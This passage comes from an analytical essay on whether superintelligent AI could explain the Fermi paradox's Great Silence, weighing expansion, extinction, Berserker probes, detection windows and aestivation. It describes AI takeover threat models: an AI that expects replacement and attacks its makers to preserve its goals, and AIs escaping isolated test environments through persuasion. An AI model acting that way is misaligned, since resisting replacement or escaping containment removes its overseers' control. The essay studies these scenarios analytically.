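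A colony could reduce the danger by refusing software and limiting contact with Earth, but it would lose much of the benefit of belonging to a larger civilisation. Greater distance would also help. If a colony were ten light years away and the ASI sent a ship at a tenth of the speed of light, a radio warning would arrive 90 years before the ship. But a transmitted copy of the ASI would travel as fast as the warning, and the colonists would need to avoid running it. They might build their own AI to defend them, but to rely on it they would need to have solved the problem that destroyed their home planet.

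The test outposts have a similar weakness, because researchers can learn from an experiment only if information comes back, and an ASI skilled at persuasion could use that connection to escape. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were far less capable than an ASI, yet they got out of a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The outposts would also have to exist before anyone built an ASI to test, and Garrett argues that most civilisations run out of time.

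Defenders of the refuge can reply that an ASI might not pursue distant settlers. Garrett's suggested motive, that its makers take up energy and space, gives it little reason to cross light years to remove a small colony. The colony could then survive and eventually expand, so the civilisation would not have failed. An ASI that did pursue settlers from star to star would itself be spreading through the Galaxy, and the destruction of its makers would not explain why we see nothing.

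## Checking whether the AI would outlast its makers and be visible

The destruction version explains what happens to the makers, but an AI that outlives them is itself a technological civilisation. If it spreads from star to star, the silence remains unexplained, even if every civilisation builds ASI and none survives it.

### How the objection developed

The objection follows from how Hanson defined the filter. In *Beware future filters* (Hanson, 2010), he counted stars rather than species. More than 10²⁰ of the stars we can see are billions of years old, and none has given rise to a visible interstellar civilisation. This count doesn't depend on who runs the civilisation, so if an ASI wipes out a planet's inhabitants and then expands across the Galaxy, their star has still passed through the filter.

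The researcher Katja Grace made the point on her blog the next day, in a post titled "Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters". A light cone here is the whole region that something starting now could ever reach, given that nothing travels faster than light. In this November post, Grace denied only that an expanding AI could be the filter; she did not claim that humanity is safe. In March of the same year, *SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) had argued that much of the filter probably lies ahead of us. It used the self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning from one's own existence that favours hypotheses on which more observers exist.

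Hanson remarked in brackets that the disaster ahead "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". An unfriendly AI, or UFAI, is one whose goals are bad for people. Gregory Lewis noticed the remark and brought the argument to the online forum LessWrong in 2012 with *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*. He later put a copy on his website as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (Lewis, 2015).

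Lewis concluded that the belief that most of the filter lies ahead of us conflicts with the belief that unfriendly AI is the main danger ahead, though people often hold both. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations in the Galaxy have reached our stage and that expanding AIs replaced 900 of them. The Galaxy should then contain hundreds of expanding AIs. Since we see none, either very few civilisations ever reached our stage or something else stopped them. Lewis added that AI could still be very dangerous. For example, a planet might have one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing intelligent life, and that life might then have only one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of ASI.

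Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Sandberg's at the Future of Humanity Institute, summarised the argument in a few sentences in *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* (2014). He reasoned that a civilisation with AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must strike before a civilisation builds AI. If AI is easy to build, humanity could have built it already, so the filter is behind us. Otherwise, AI is hard. The argument does not require the AI to kill anyone, because an obedient AI would be just as useful for reaching other stars. Progress in AI since 2014 makes it less plausible that AI is hard, although nobody has built an ASI.

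One reader replied that "easily" needs stronger support here than in an ordinary forecast. If a Great Filter exists, something surprising must be true somewhere, so we cannot reject an explanation just because it looks unlikely. This is a good reason not to treat the objection as proof. Someone who thinks ASI is the filter can answer the objection with an unlikely-looking scenario, but they have to show that it is more likely than the rival explanations, including the possibility that life is rare.

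The objection is easy to overlook. Bostrom listed artificial general intelligence as a possible late filter in 2008. Hanson and Sandberg both restated the objection in June 2026, two years after Garrett's paper.

Garrett himself gives some support to the idea that the AI would outlast its makers. He says machine civilisations would be well suited to space and, in a passage that Centauri Dreams reproduces, notes that many people expect the first extraterrestrial intelligence we meet to be a machine. He also mentions Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send very light electronic craft to the nearest star, and thinks the first attempts could succeed this century with AI on board. He suggests that a war could destroy the machines along with their makers, but gives little reason to think that an ASI that had won would also disappear.

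### Why many goals favour expansion

A successor AI does not have to be curious or ambitious to spread, because the energy and materials around other stars would help with almost any goal.

The clearest cases are goals that can never be finished. An AI built to prove as many theorems as possible could always prove more with another star's energy. The same is true of an AI that makes a product, stores information or simulates happy minds. These goals are very different, but more resources would help an AI pursue any of them.

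Even a limited goal can favour expansion. An AI that has to keep the temperature of one lake within a degree of its target would need very little power, but it could never be completely certain of succeeding. Spare equipment and reserves of energy might raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, and defences against asteroids might raise it further. If the lake is the AI's only concern, it has no reason to stop making these small improvements.

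Readers of Armstrong's post disagreed about how far this reasoning goes. One wrote that energy is useful for nearly any final goal, so it is implausible that a powerful AI would stop looking for it at the edge of its own planetary system. Another replied that energy from other stars would take too long to arrive to be of much use to an AI with a local goal. This reader could not think of a likely goal for one planetary system that would require an AI to spend hundreds of thousands of years taking over a galaxy.

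The reply is good. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, so an AI looking after a lake could use vastly more energy than we do before it needed a second star. But an AI that used a large share of its own star's output would give off a lot of waste heat, so it could be visible without leaving its star system.

Rivals give an AI with only local goals another reason to expand. An ASI from elsewhere might one day arrive and take what the local AI values. Many sets of values would allow an AI to leave the rest of the Galaxy alone, but far fewer would if that meant a competitor could have it. Reaching the neighbouring stars first might be the protection that takes the fewest resources.

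These arguments show that many goals would probably lead an AI to expand, but not that all would. The objection succeeds, however, even if only a tiny minority of successor AIs expand.

### How long expansion would take

Michael Hart calculated in 1975 that ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could spread through the Galaxy in about 650,000 years without pausing at their stops. Because nobody has arrived, he concluded that the Galaxy has no other civilisations. Frank Tipler strengthened the argument by replacing the settlers with self-copying probes, since a civilisation would have to build only a few of them.

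The table shows how long a wave of probes would take to cross 100,000 light years if it stopped every ten light years to build new probes.

| Speed of travel | No stops | 500 years at each stop | 5,000 years at each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 1 million years | 6 million years | 51 million years |
| 1% of light speed | 10 million years | 15 million years | 60 million years |

The longest of these times is less than 1 per cent of the Galaxy's age. If the stops are long, a tenfold difference in speed hardly matters. The number of probes is not much of a limit either. If each probe builds one copy of itself and both carry on, the number of probes doubles each time, and 37 doublings produce more than 100 billion, about one for every star.

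Even the speeds of existing spacecraft would not rule out expansion. Voyager 1 is leaving the Solar System at about 17 kilometres per second, and at that speed a craft would cross the Galaxy in about 1.8 billion years. A probe would have to keep working for tens of thousands of years between neighbouring stars, which is much harder than reaching that speed.

#### The cost of reaching other galaxies

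In 2013 Armstrong and Sandberg estimated how much energy it would take to spread between galaxies. According to a reader of *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, they found that about six hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send 40 probes, in case some failed, to every galaxy we could ever reach.

Another reader calculated that the Sun's total output over six hours equals about 15 billion years of humanity's present energy use. Only engineering on the scale of a star could collect that much energy so quickly, but an AI that captured a millionth of the Sun's output could collect it in about 700 years.

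The sceptical reader also doubted the probes, because the estimate relies on craft that weigh only grams, survive for millions of years and then build almost anything from what they find. Someone else questioned whether a civilisation could mine a planet such as Mercury and get back more energy than the mining used. These doubts are reasonable for spreading between galaxies, but expansion within the Galaxy requires much less, since each probe need only reach the next star.

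#### If space is too hard to cross

A stronger form of this doubt is that nothing able to copy itself could survive a journey between stars. The reader who proposed it pointed out that spacecraft often fail and that a long-distance ship must carry everything it needs. Another reader answered that three of the five probes humans had sent out of the planetary system still worked in 2014, including two with 1970s technology. But Voyager 1 had then covered only about one two-thousandth of the distance to the nearest star, so its survival is little evidence that a probe could last the whole journey.

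If this doubt is correct, the successor-AI objection fails, but ASI also becomes unnecessary as an explanation. The journey would be at least as hard for living settlers as for machines, so the distance between the stars would be the filter, keeping civilisations at home whether or not they built ASI.

Expansion could also stall if colonies lose interest in founding others. This is less likely to stop an AI, since it could send out copies of itself with the same goals. A single AI that found a reliable way to preserve its goals could keep the expansion going.

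#### Whether we would see it coming

The faster an AI expands, the less warning we would get. If an AI 50,000 light years away began spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, the light from its first projects would reach us 450,000 years before its probes. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the light would arrive only about 500 years before them.

Lewis allowed for this by saying that we might see nothing because an expanding AI would already have wiped us out. Looking at the sky is therefore a poor way to test for a very fast expansion. We would have only a short time to notice it, and if it had already killed everyone, we would not be here to look. Slower expansions remain visible for much longer, and we could see them in other galaxies as well as our own.

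An AI that spread to gather resources would take planets apart or capture starlight, and we would be much more likely to notice that than small probes. So the usual reply to Hart and Tipler, that we haven't properly searched for small probes, does little to defend the claim that AI is the Great Filter.

### An AI that dies with its makers

The simplest answer to the objection is that the AI dies too, because it kills the people who keep it running before it has robots to replace them.

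This scenario requires the AI to last long enough to kill everyone but not long enough to become independent. If it stopped working a month after its attack, some of the isolated communities that the RAND team described would probably live to rebuild. To find them all, it would need working machines and a supply of energy for years without human help, and it might then be able to continue indefinitely.

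The AI could avoid this problem by using a weapon that keeps working after the AI stops. The strong greenhouse gases in the RAND study, for example, would keep heating the planet. However, an AI with the industry to make enough of them is less likely to break down.

#### A hurried takeover

An intelligent AI should notice that it still needs people, but it might attack too soon if it is short of time. Suppose it expects its developers to replace it in six months with a model that has different goals. Waiting would mean losing everything it is trying to achieve, while attacking now would give it a 5 per cent chance of surviving without people and a 95 per cent chance of wrecking both sides. Attacking is then the better choice for the AI, even though it will probably fail.

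This is a believable motive, but the gamble will sometimes succeed. If 1,000 civilisations met such an AI and every attack killed the makers, about 50 of the AIs would survive and be free to expand. For 50 million civilisations, the limit is again about one success in 72 million. An AI with nothing to lose might still attack at those odds, but it is hard to see why nearly every AI would be that desperate.

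The disaster also has to destroy the machines as completely as the people. One solar-powered factory with a stored copy of the AI might be enough for the machines to start again, even if it took 10,000 years.

#### Destruction just before superintelligence

A civilisation might instead destroy itself shortly before it builds an ASI, leaving no successor. One reader of Armstrong's post suggested this, and another objected that different civilisations would develop technologies in different orders. Such self-destruction would be a strong filter only if the deadly technology came directly before ASI everywhere, as AI-controlled weapons might.

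Garrett's scenario of a war between AI-armed powers fits this description. It avoids the objection completely, because nobody in it has built anything that could outlast the civilisation. But it relies on war, the route least likely to kill everyone.

### An AI with limited goals

An AI might survive but have no goals beyond its home planet. A reader of *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* thought this could be the usual outcome. In the reader's view, most dangerous AIs would be accidents during attempts to build a safe one, or weapons that got out of control. Developers who cared about safety would restrict their early models' goals to their own planet, to make the models easier to understand and to limit any damage. Weapon makers would do the same for efficiency. The filter would then be that the vast majority of AIs never leave their original planetary system.

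We can imagine such an AI. A defence system might conclude that killing everyone was the only way to prevent war, then guard the empty planet for the next billion years without harming anyone elsewhere.

But the makers would have to set a limit that worked perfectly to keep the AI on their planet, despite having failed to give it a goal that kept them alive. This could happen in some civilisations, since a geographical limit may be easier to specify than human wellbeing, but there is no obvious reason for it to happen in nearly all of them. Even if only one fatal AI in a million had a goal that led it to expand, Garrett's 50 million civilisations would have produced 50 such AIs.

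A goal that seems to concern only one planet can also lead an AI to spread beyond it. Another reader proposed an AI that wants to reduce suffering and therefore destroys all life on its planet. Others pointed out that such an AI would probably realise that life could develop elsewhere and take steps to prevent it. To do that, it would have to cross the Galaxy.

The limits would also have to last. The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in 2024 that machines need not be expansionist, because natural selection would not shape them as it shaped living things. This may be true of a single machine that never copies itself. But among machines that do, selection can begin with a single copying error, because a version that spreads a little more will leave more copies than one that stays put. An ASI could check its copies very carefully, but every ASI would have to do so for billions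 of years.

*The Dark Planet* offers a more general reason for AIs to stay at home. It objects that expansion is only an assumption, and argues that physics and the efficiency of computation make greedy expansion either impossible or strategically suicidal. In its account, an ASI could stay where it is, compute at extremely small scales, and create as many virtual universes as it liked. If this is a fact about physics, it applies everywhere, which is an advantage over an explanation that relies on each developer's choices. But efficient computers still need energy, and an AI that can compute more with each unit of energy may want to compute more. An AI that survives this way also belongs to the silence version of the claim, since it still exists and we have only failed to detect it.

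### Machines that stop when people are gone

In Dougan's account of depopulation, nobody kills anyone. The machines are only tools, and they stop when the last people are gone.

He expects the average number of children per woman to fall to about 1.35 in the 2200s, below the 2.1 needed to keep a population steady. In his model, the world's population then shrinks tenfold about every 150 years, from 10 million in 2549 to 10,000 in 3002. If the average fell to 0.6, which he gives as South Korea's present level, the population would shrink tenfold about every 54 years and reach 10,000 in 2434.

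Dougan believes the same thing could happen to other species for four reasons. An intelligent species reaches the top of its food chain and no longer has to replace young lost to predators. Medicine keeps more of its young alive. The species learns to control reproduction. Finally, life becomes comfortable enough that its members would rather do other things than raise offspring. AI makes the decline harder to reverse, because machines keep living standards high while the population falls.

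The model applies one average birth rate to everyone, which is a weakness. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a group whose women have three children on average, and the children keep their parents' habits. In a world of ten billion people, the group starts with ten million members. After ten generations, or about 300 years, it would have about 350 million, while everyone else, at 1.35 children per woman, would have shrunk to about 120 million. This is not a forecast, because children often leave such groups, but extinction would require every group to keep shrinking. Dougan accepts that the population could fall and then recover, but says there is no evidence that it will.

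His argument about machines has a different problem, which is that it assumes a machine must be conscious to colonise the universe. He writes that machines will not become conscious, "otherwise we would see them colonising the universe". But a probe that mines an asteroid, builds a copy of itself and sends it onwards only has to follow instructions. Colonisation depends instead on whether machines can run without people, and a declining population would have strong reason to build machines that can.

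Dougan also has to assume that many other civilisations exist for the absence of such machines to support his conclusion about machine consciousness. If ours is the first or only civilisation in the Galaxy, we would see no conscious machines even if they were easy to build.

His account does not help the claim about ASI much. Machines that remain tools would not decide to kill their makers, so his account is incompatible with a takeover. It fits better with a gradual loss of control, but then the automated economy might keep running after its people were gone.

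It also has to hold everywhere. A population that takes centuries to disappear has time to send out self-copying probes, perhaps as a memorial or to carry on its culture. In Dougan's main forecast, a million people are still alive in 2700. One species that sent out such probes would be enough to fill the Galaxy with machines.

### Adding the escapes together

Different civilisations' AIs could go unseen for different reasons. Some might die with their makers, others might have limited goals, and others might simply stop. In the June 2026 discussion, the researcher Gavin Leech gave three such possibilities chances of 20, 5 and 2 per cent. He said the figures were made up, and they are useful only as an exercise.

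If a civilisation can meet only one of these fates, the chances add up to 27 per cent. The other 73 per cent of civilisations would leave something visible. If their fates are independent, the chance of silence falls quickly as the number of civilisations rises:

- With one civilisation, it is 27 per cent.
- With two, it is about 7 per cent.
- With three, it is about 2 per cent.
- With ten, it is 0.27¹⁰, or about 2 in a million.

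The figures are invented, so we should check how much the answer depends on them. If each were three times as high, the total would be 81 per cent and the chance of silence among ten civilisations would rise to about 12 per cent. Among 100 civilisations, it would still be less than one in a billion. If we assume high figures, the escapes can therefore explain silence among a few civilisations, but not among many.

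If the fates of successor AIs share a cause, the chance that we see none of them need not fall as the number of civilisations rises. A defender of the ASI explanation would therefore do better to look for a fact about technology that makes every successor AI disappear than to list more ways a single one might disappear or go unseen.

### One early AI that silences the rest

The Berserker hypothesis does not depend on any such fact. It is named after Fred Saberhagen's series of novels about machines that destroy life wherever they find it. According to the hypothesis, self-copying probes have killed the civilisations that we might otherwise have detected. In his 1983 paper on the Great Silence, David Brin pointed out that this "need only happen once" to determine conditions throughout the Galaxy.

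This explanation requires only one AI to expand early and suppress everyone who comes later, whereas all the others require nearly every AI to disappear or stay at home. It would be enough for one civilisation in 50 million to produce such an AI. Brin thought the hypothesis agreed with all the known facts.

However, the Berserker hypothesis is a different claim from Garrett's, in which each civilisation dies because of the AI it builds. Under the Berserker hypothesis, most civilisations die because of an AI that another one built, perhaps billions of years earlier, and they may never build an ASI themselves.

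The early AI would also need a long head start. Crossing the Galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light would take it at least a million years, and at Garrett's birth rate 10,000 new civilisations would appear in that time, or 100,000 if it travelled at 1 per cent of the speed of light. If one in a thousand of them began its own expansion, the first AI would face between 10 and 100 rivals. It would have to defeat them all without leaving anything that we could see, and then police the Galaxy while deliberately keeping its own expansion quiet. This would be easier if civilisations were rarer, but their rarity would then already explain more of the silence.

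#### Why Earth was spared

The obvious difficulty is that we are still here. Sandberg and Armstrong concluded in 2013 that even slowly multiplying Berserker probes would very probably have found and destroyed humanity already. Earth's air has reliably contained plenty of oxygen, an easily detected sign of life, for about 400 million years. That is 40 times as long as probes would need to cross the Galaxy at 1 per cent of the speed of light without stopping. An AI that wanted no competitors could have sterilised the planet long before humans evolved.

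Perhaps the probes react only to radio signals. Humanity has been broadcasting strongly for about 90 years. If the nearest probe is four light years away and travels at a tenth of the speed of light, the signals would reach it in four years and it would take another 40 to get here, so it should have arrived decades ago. A probe more than about eight light years away would not have had time to get here yet, so a thinly spread fleet could explain why we are still alive.

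Probes spread that thinly would often arrive too late to prevent a rival ASI. If the nearest probe were 20 light years away, it would reach a civilisation 220 years after its first broadcasts, but on Garrett's timeline, a civilisation builds ASI about a century after it starts transmitting. An AI determined to prevent rivals would place its probes closer together, and we would probably have met one.

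The probes might also be triggered by something other than radio. In Arthur C. Clarke's story "The Sentinel", aliens leave a device near a planet where intelligence may develop, and it stays inactive until the inhabitants are advanced enough to find it. A Berserker could likewise attack only when a species settled another world or built an ASI. We cannot rule this out, since a small inactive probe in the Solar System could easily have escaped notice. But the AI would gain nothing obvious by waiting, and it would risk letting its target become strong enough to fight back. And if the trigger is always assumed to be something just beyond what humanity has done so far, the idea fits any history we might have had, so our survival is not evidence for it.

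## Testing whether a surviving civilisation could become undetectable

A civilisation might survive ASI, or leave a successor AI behind, and astronomers might still find nothing. Garrett set out this silence version of the claim in 2025 and restated it in July 2026. In his account, a civilisation can go silent without dying out, because its technology improves so quickly, especially once AI drives it, that it soon gives up the kinds of signal we know how to look for.

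### How Garrett calculates the detection window

Sagan had suggested in 1973 that a civilisation 1,000 years ahead of ours might be undetectable, because it would use technologies and even laws of nature that we have not discovered. Garrett replaced the fixed 1,000 years with a period that depends on the speed of progress. His derivation has four steps:

1. A civilisation's technological level, K, grows exponentially from a starting level K₀. After t years it is K₀ × e^(αt), where α is the growth rate.
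2. We can detect the civilisation only while K is between two limits. Below Kmin its signals are too weak to notice from another star. Above Kmax it uses physical principles or channels that we do not know about.
3. It reaches Kmin after ln(Kmin/K₀)/α years and Kmax after ln(Kmax/K₀)/α years.
4. The detection window is the difference between these times, and the starting level cancels out:

detection window = ln(Kmax/Kmin)/α

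Garrett sets the ratio of Kmax to Kmin at one million, his estimate of how much a technology improves between becoming detectable from other stars and going out of use. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, which is equivalent to about 20 doublings, so the technology is detectable for about 20 times as long as it takes to double.

| Pace of progress | Doubling time | α per year | Detection window | Civilisations detectable at once |
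|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before industry | 100 years | 0.007 | 2,000 years | 20 |
| Late 20th century | 25 years | 0.03 | 500 years | 5 |
| Early AI era | 5 years | 0.14 | 100 years | 1 |
| Driven by ASI | 8 months | 1 | 14 years | 0.14 |

The last column assumes one new civilisation per century, as Garrett does. He took the two longest doubling times from Buckminster Fuller's estimates of how fast human knowledge was growing before 1900 and around 1950. His five-year figure is a compromise between AI, whose capability he thinks doubles in a year or less, and technologies that hardly change.

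The last column uses the equation from Garrett's 2024 paper, with the detection window in place of L. A window of 100 to 200 years gives one or two detectable civilisations, just as a lifetime of 100 to 200 years did. In the 2024 paper the civilisations died at the end of that time, whereas now they may survive undetected for eons, which Garrett calls a "transcendence filter". The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to judge which is more likely.

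His main evidence is the history of radio on Earth. From about 1930 to 1990, the planet's signal was dominated by a small number of powerful transmitters that broadcast on narrow frequency bands in nearly all directions. Billions of weak devices that spread their signals over wide bands have since taken over. Most searches still look for the older kind of signal, so they are already poorly suited to detecting technology like ours.

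But Earth is still detectable. Garrett cites simulations in which a sufficiently advanced civilisation could detect the combined leakage from our mobile networks and radar. The change only made Earth harder to find with one kind of search.

### What the model takes for granted

The formula uses a single growth rate, although the rate changes in Garrett's own examples. In the July 2026 version, Garrett calls a constant rate a first approximation and says that the whole history of growth determines the window. If a civilisation's first ten doublings take 25 years each and the next ten take five years each, its window is 300 years, and the first ten doublings take up 250 of them. A late burst of AI-driven progress can shorten only the part of the window that remains.

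Growth rates would also differ between civilisations. Suppose 99 per cent are detectable for 14 years, and the other 1 per cent develop slowly and are detectable for 2,000 years. The average is then 34 years, and the slow civilisations make up nearly 60 per cent of those we could detect at any time. Garrett recognises this effect and expects searches to find the slow ones first.

He also assumes that growth continues until the civilisation passes Kmax. Single technologies usually improve quickly and then level off, but he argues that new ones keep replacing them, so overall growth continues. AI strengthens the argument because it speeds up invention in every field. Even so, a civilisation might stop advancing for cultural, political or environmental reasons, and a few long pauses would greatly lengthen the average detectable window. If one civilisation in 1,000 stayed at a detectable level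 for ten million years, the average window would grow by 10,000 years, and we could detect about 100 civilisations at once instead of one. Searches so far could easily have missed 100 radio civilisations, so this does not refute Garrett, but his very short windows require almost every civilisation to keep advancing.

The ratio of one million has little effect on the length of the window, although it looks like the weakest number because Garrett chose it without measuring anything. A ratio of a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) would mean 50 doublings instead of 20, which at five years per doubling gives a window of 250 years instead of 100.

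The upper limit, Kmax, matters far more. Garrett defines it as the level above which our instruments cannot detect a civilisation's technology. The model therefore assumes, rather than shows, that advanced civilisations become undetectable, and calculates how soon this happens.

The assumption is reasonable for communication. Garrett suggests that neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything, might replace radio, because a civilisation could send them in a narrow beam and encode a lot of data in it. But new technologies often don't replace old ones. People have had aeroplanes for more than a century and still send most heavy goods by ship. Garrett also points out that narrow-band radio is an efficient way to attract attention at any level of technology, so an advanced AI might build much stronger beacons than ours, which would keep it detectable.

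For waste heat, there may be no upper limit, since every technology that uses energy produces it. Without a Kmax, the formula no longer gives a short window, and the civilisation stays detectable for as long as it uses a lot of energy.

### Beacons, large structures and the limits of growth

Garrett lists several ways a civilisation could stay detectable for longer. It might build beacons to run unattended for thousands of years. Structures around a star could last for millions of years. Old infrastructure is expensive to replace, so a society may keep using a detectable technology long after inventing a better one.

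Even a modest number of beacons would make up for the short window in which civilisations themselves can be detected. If one civilisation in ten left a beacon that ran for 10,000 years, about ten beacons would be transmitting at any time for every civilisation still inside its 100-year window. Garrett says we might expect to have found such beacons already. This fits poorly with his 2024 point that large telescopes see only a small patch of sky at once.

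He also accepts that physics limits growth. If humanity's energy use doubled every five years, then within about 65 years we would be releasing as much heat on Earth as the planet absorbs from the Sun, and within about 220 years we would be using the Sun's entire output. A civilisation cannot sustain that growth for long on its own planet. It can move its industry into space, where the heat may become visible from other stars, or it can stop increasing its energy use.

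Technology can improve without using more energy, as it did when LED lamps replaced incandescent bulbs. A civilisation could therefore keep advancing in Garrett's sense while its energy use stayed level. The silence version depends on knowledge growing quickly while energy use hardly grows, but the model gives no reason to expect this combination.

Garrett says his central result holds despite all these complications. This is true for any single kind of signal that a civilisation might stop sending, such as television broadcasts. But he also recommends that astronomers put more effort into signs that last far longer than the window, including waste heat. If such signs are common, a short radio window cannot explain why nobody has seen them.

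### A million civilisations that leave no trace

The silence version implies that the Galaxy could contain many civilisations we cannot detect. Garrett does not say how long civilisations survive after they become undetectable. If they last 100 million years on average and one is born per century, a million exist in the Galaxy at once, of which on average only one is inside its 100-year window. If the rest are spread evenly through a disc 100,000 light years across and 1,000 thick, the nearest is typically about 100 light years away.

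All of the million civilisations have to avoid leaving a lasting, visible trace. If a large structure stays visible for a million years, the average number in view stays below one only if fewer than about one civilisation in 10,000 ever builds such a structure. That is a chance of one in a trillion per civilisation per year. For expansion across the Galaxy, the limit is the same as in the destruction version, about one civilisation in 72 million.

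The longer a civilisation survives, the harder it is to stay within these limits. Over 100 million years, it may have many new governments, factions and machines, any of which could start building, which an extinct civilisation cannot do.

If a civilisation 100 light years away used only as much energy as humanity does now, we could not detect its waste heat. But to stay undetectable, it would have to stay small. Starting from our level, it would reach its star's full output within 100 million years unless it kept the average growth in its energy use below about 0.00003 per cent a year. If there were a million such civilisations, they would need a common reason to limit their growth for that long.

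Garrett mentions that a civilisation might hide deliberately, for example by cloaking its planet so that astronomers cannot see it pass in front of its star. Many species might want to hide from an unknown enemy. But they would have to start before the enemy noticed them, and the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere has been a detectable sign of life for hundreds of millions of years. Writers on the Fermi paradox have also proposed several reasons why a civilisation might be quiet without trying to hide.

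### Turning inward

The futurist John Smart argued in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) that all sufficiently advanced civilisations move into what he calls inner space. In his account, they make their technology smaller, denser and more efficient, and put their effort into computation and simulated experience instead of distant planets. In Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), he describes the physical limit of this process as something like a black hole. A few astrophysicists have speculated that such places might connect civilisations "instantly", and Smart imagines the civilisations comparing what each has learned.

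A major advantage of Smart's idea is that it offers a cause common to all civilisations. He compares the universe to a living thing. Much of evolution is unpredictable, but development follows a fixed course, as it does in genetically identical twins or in two stars of the same type. If intelligence also develops along a fixed course, a million civilisations could all turn inward without agreeing to.

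The comparison does not show that such a course exists. Twins develop alike because they have the same genes, and similar stars do so because the same few forces act on similar amounts of gas. Civilisations share the laws of physics, but they would develop alike only if those laws determined what they want as well as what they can build. On Earth, computers have become smaller and more efficient for decades, but people have used the gains to run far more computers, and their total energy use has grown.

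A black hole could hide a civilisation's waste heat. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) note in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that very massive black holes are now far colder than the background radiation that fills space. Smart's civilisations could therefore use one to compute on a large scale without glowing in the infrared. They would still have to travel to a black hole or make one, and if there were a million such civilisations, every one would have to do so without leaving a visible building site.

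### Waiting for a colder universe

The paper by Sandberg and colleagues is mainly about a different reason for the silence. They suggest that advanced civilisations are asleep, waiting for the universe to cool. They call this aestivation, the word for animals sleeping through a hot summer.

The argument starts from a law that sets a minimum price for erasing information. To erase one bit, a computer must use at least this much energy:

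minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings into which the computer releases its heat, and k is a physical constant. Some calculations can avoid this use of energy by never erasing anything, but correcting errors always requires some erasure. A colder universe therefore lets a civilisation do more computing with the same energy.

Space now has a background temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In roughly 1.4 trillion years it will approach a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, 10³⁰ times colder. A civilisation that waited until then could in principle do 10³⁰ times as much computing with the same energy. By the paper's estimate, converting the mass of the Earth alone into energy then would power more computing than burning the whole observable universe today. Waiting only about 270 billion years, after which further cooling no longer reduces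 errors in stored data, would still multiply the computing by hundreds of millions.

Such a civilisation would first spread out to secure as much matter as possible, then shut down and leave machines on guard. Sandberg and colleagues expect the expansion to be brief and the civilisation to be compact and inactive afterwards, so we would be unlikely to notice it at either stage.

They recognise that the idea seems to require all civilisations to behave alike, and that "it only takes one unusual civilization" to spoil it. They answer that a civilisation planning to wake up in a trillion years has a reason to protect its supplies, so its guards might stop anyone else in its territory from launching self-copying probes. One old civilisation could then keep a vast region quiet without killing anyone. We would not have noticed yet, because we have not tried to launch such a probe.

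The hypothesis makes predictions that astronomers can test. Sleepers should prevent large losses of the matter they are saving. They could leave stars burning, because a star turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light over its lifetime. Collisions between galaxies throw out far more matter. Sleepers who wanted to save the dark matter around a galaxy as well as its stars would have reason to move the whole galaxy out of the way, and the effort might shine as brightly as 500 trillion Suns. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the absence of such projects rules out some kinds of sleeper in the regions astronomers have surveyed.

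#### Why waiting may gain nothing

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) raise a serious objection to the physics in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. They argue that until a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used it up, it gains nothing by waiting. Charles Bennett is a pioneer of the physics of computation.

Erasing a bit moves disorder from the computer's memory into something else. Sandberg and colleagues assumed that the disorder has to end up in the background radiation, so in their analysis the energy needed to erase a bit depended on the temperature of space. But today's universe contains many things that could absorb disorder, because their parts are not yet at the same temperature.

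Suppose a civilisation has a hot rock and a cold one. It can run an engine on the heat flowing between them, use the engine's work to clear the memory, and put the disorder into the cold rock until both rocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the rocks were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of space, so it can erase as many now as in a trillion years.

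Waiting would help only once everything the civilisation could reach was in equilibrium. Even then, it could build a box from spare matter, trap some of the background radiation inside, and run an engine on the temperature difference between the box and its other supplies. It could repeat this as long as it could find more matter. Bennett and colleagues therefore see the cooling of the universe as a further reason to take control of as much matter as possible, including matter that is cold and seems useless.

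If they are right, aestivation works against the silence version. A civilisation that cares about computing should be active and spreading now, which would make it easier to detect. However, they had to build their own simplified model because the 2017 paper did not provide one, and they warn that a more realistic treatment of the expanding universe could undermine both sides. Still, a defender of aestivation now needs a reason for waiting that answers their objection. Even a good reason would not explain why impatient civilisations stay quiet, unless somebody forced them to.

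### AI that sees no point in expanding

In a May 2026 article for the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov gave AI a more direct role in explaining the silence. According to Ivliev, Popov argues that civilisations become too complex for their members to manage, so they hand more and more of their important decisions to AI. In Popov's account, people want to expand across the Galaxy largely for prestige and romance, but a rational AI would not share these motives and would regard expansion as a waste.

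*The Dark Planet* and Rees and Livio also described AIs that stay at home. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* objects to Rees and Livio's idea on the grounds that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers is unlikely to lose all interest in expansion afterwards. This objection does not apply to Popov's version, in which the AI has not killed anyone but advises or governs a living civilisation and turns down an expensive proposal.

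Popov is probably right that prestige is a poor reason to cross the Galaxy. But rationality is about pursuing goals effectively, and it doesn't determine what those goals should be. If a civilisation wanted glory above all else, a rational AI serving it would find the most efficient way to achieve it. The explanation works only if almost no civilisation, and almost no AI, has a goal that expansion would help.

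### Expanding quietly

Ivliev replies to Popov in his June 2026 preprint, which argues that AI makes the Fermi paradox harder to resolve. He accepts that a rational AI might reject empires and heroic voyages, but thinks it would still want backups. A civilisation in one planetary system could lose everything in a single disaster, such as a war or a failure of its own AI. Small probes could carry copies of its knowledge, the genomes of its living things and instructions for rebuilding. Universe Today describes the cargo as "seeds" for restarting life elsewhere.

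Ivliev's example is a 10-kilogram probe that travels at 1 per cent of the speed of light. Its energy of motion is half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed:

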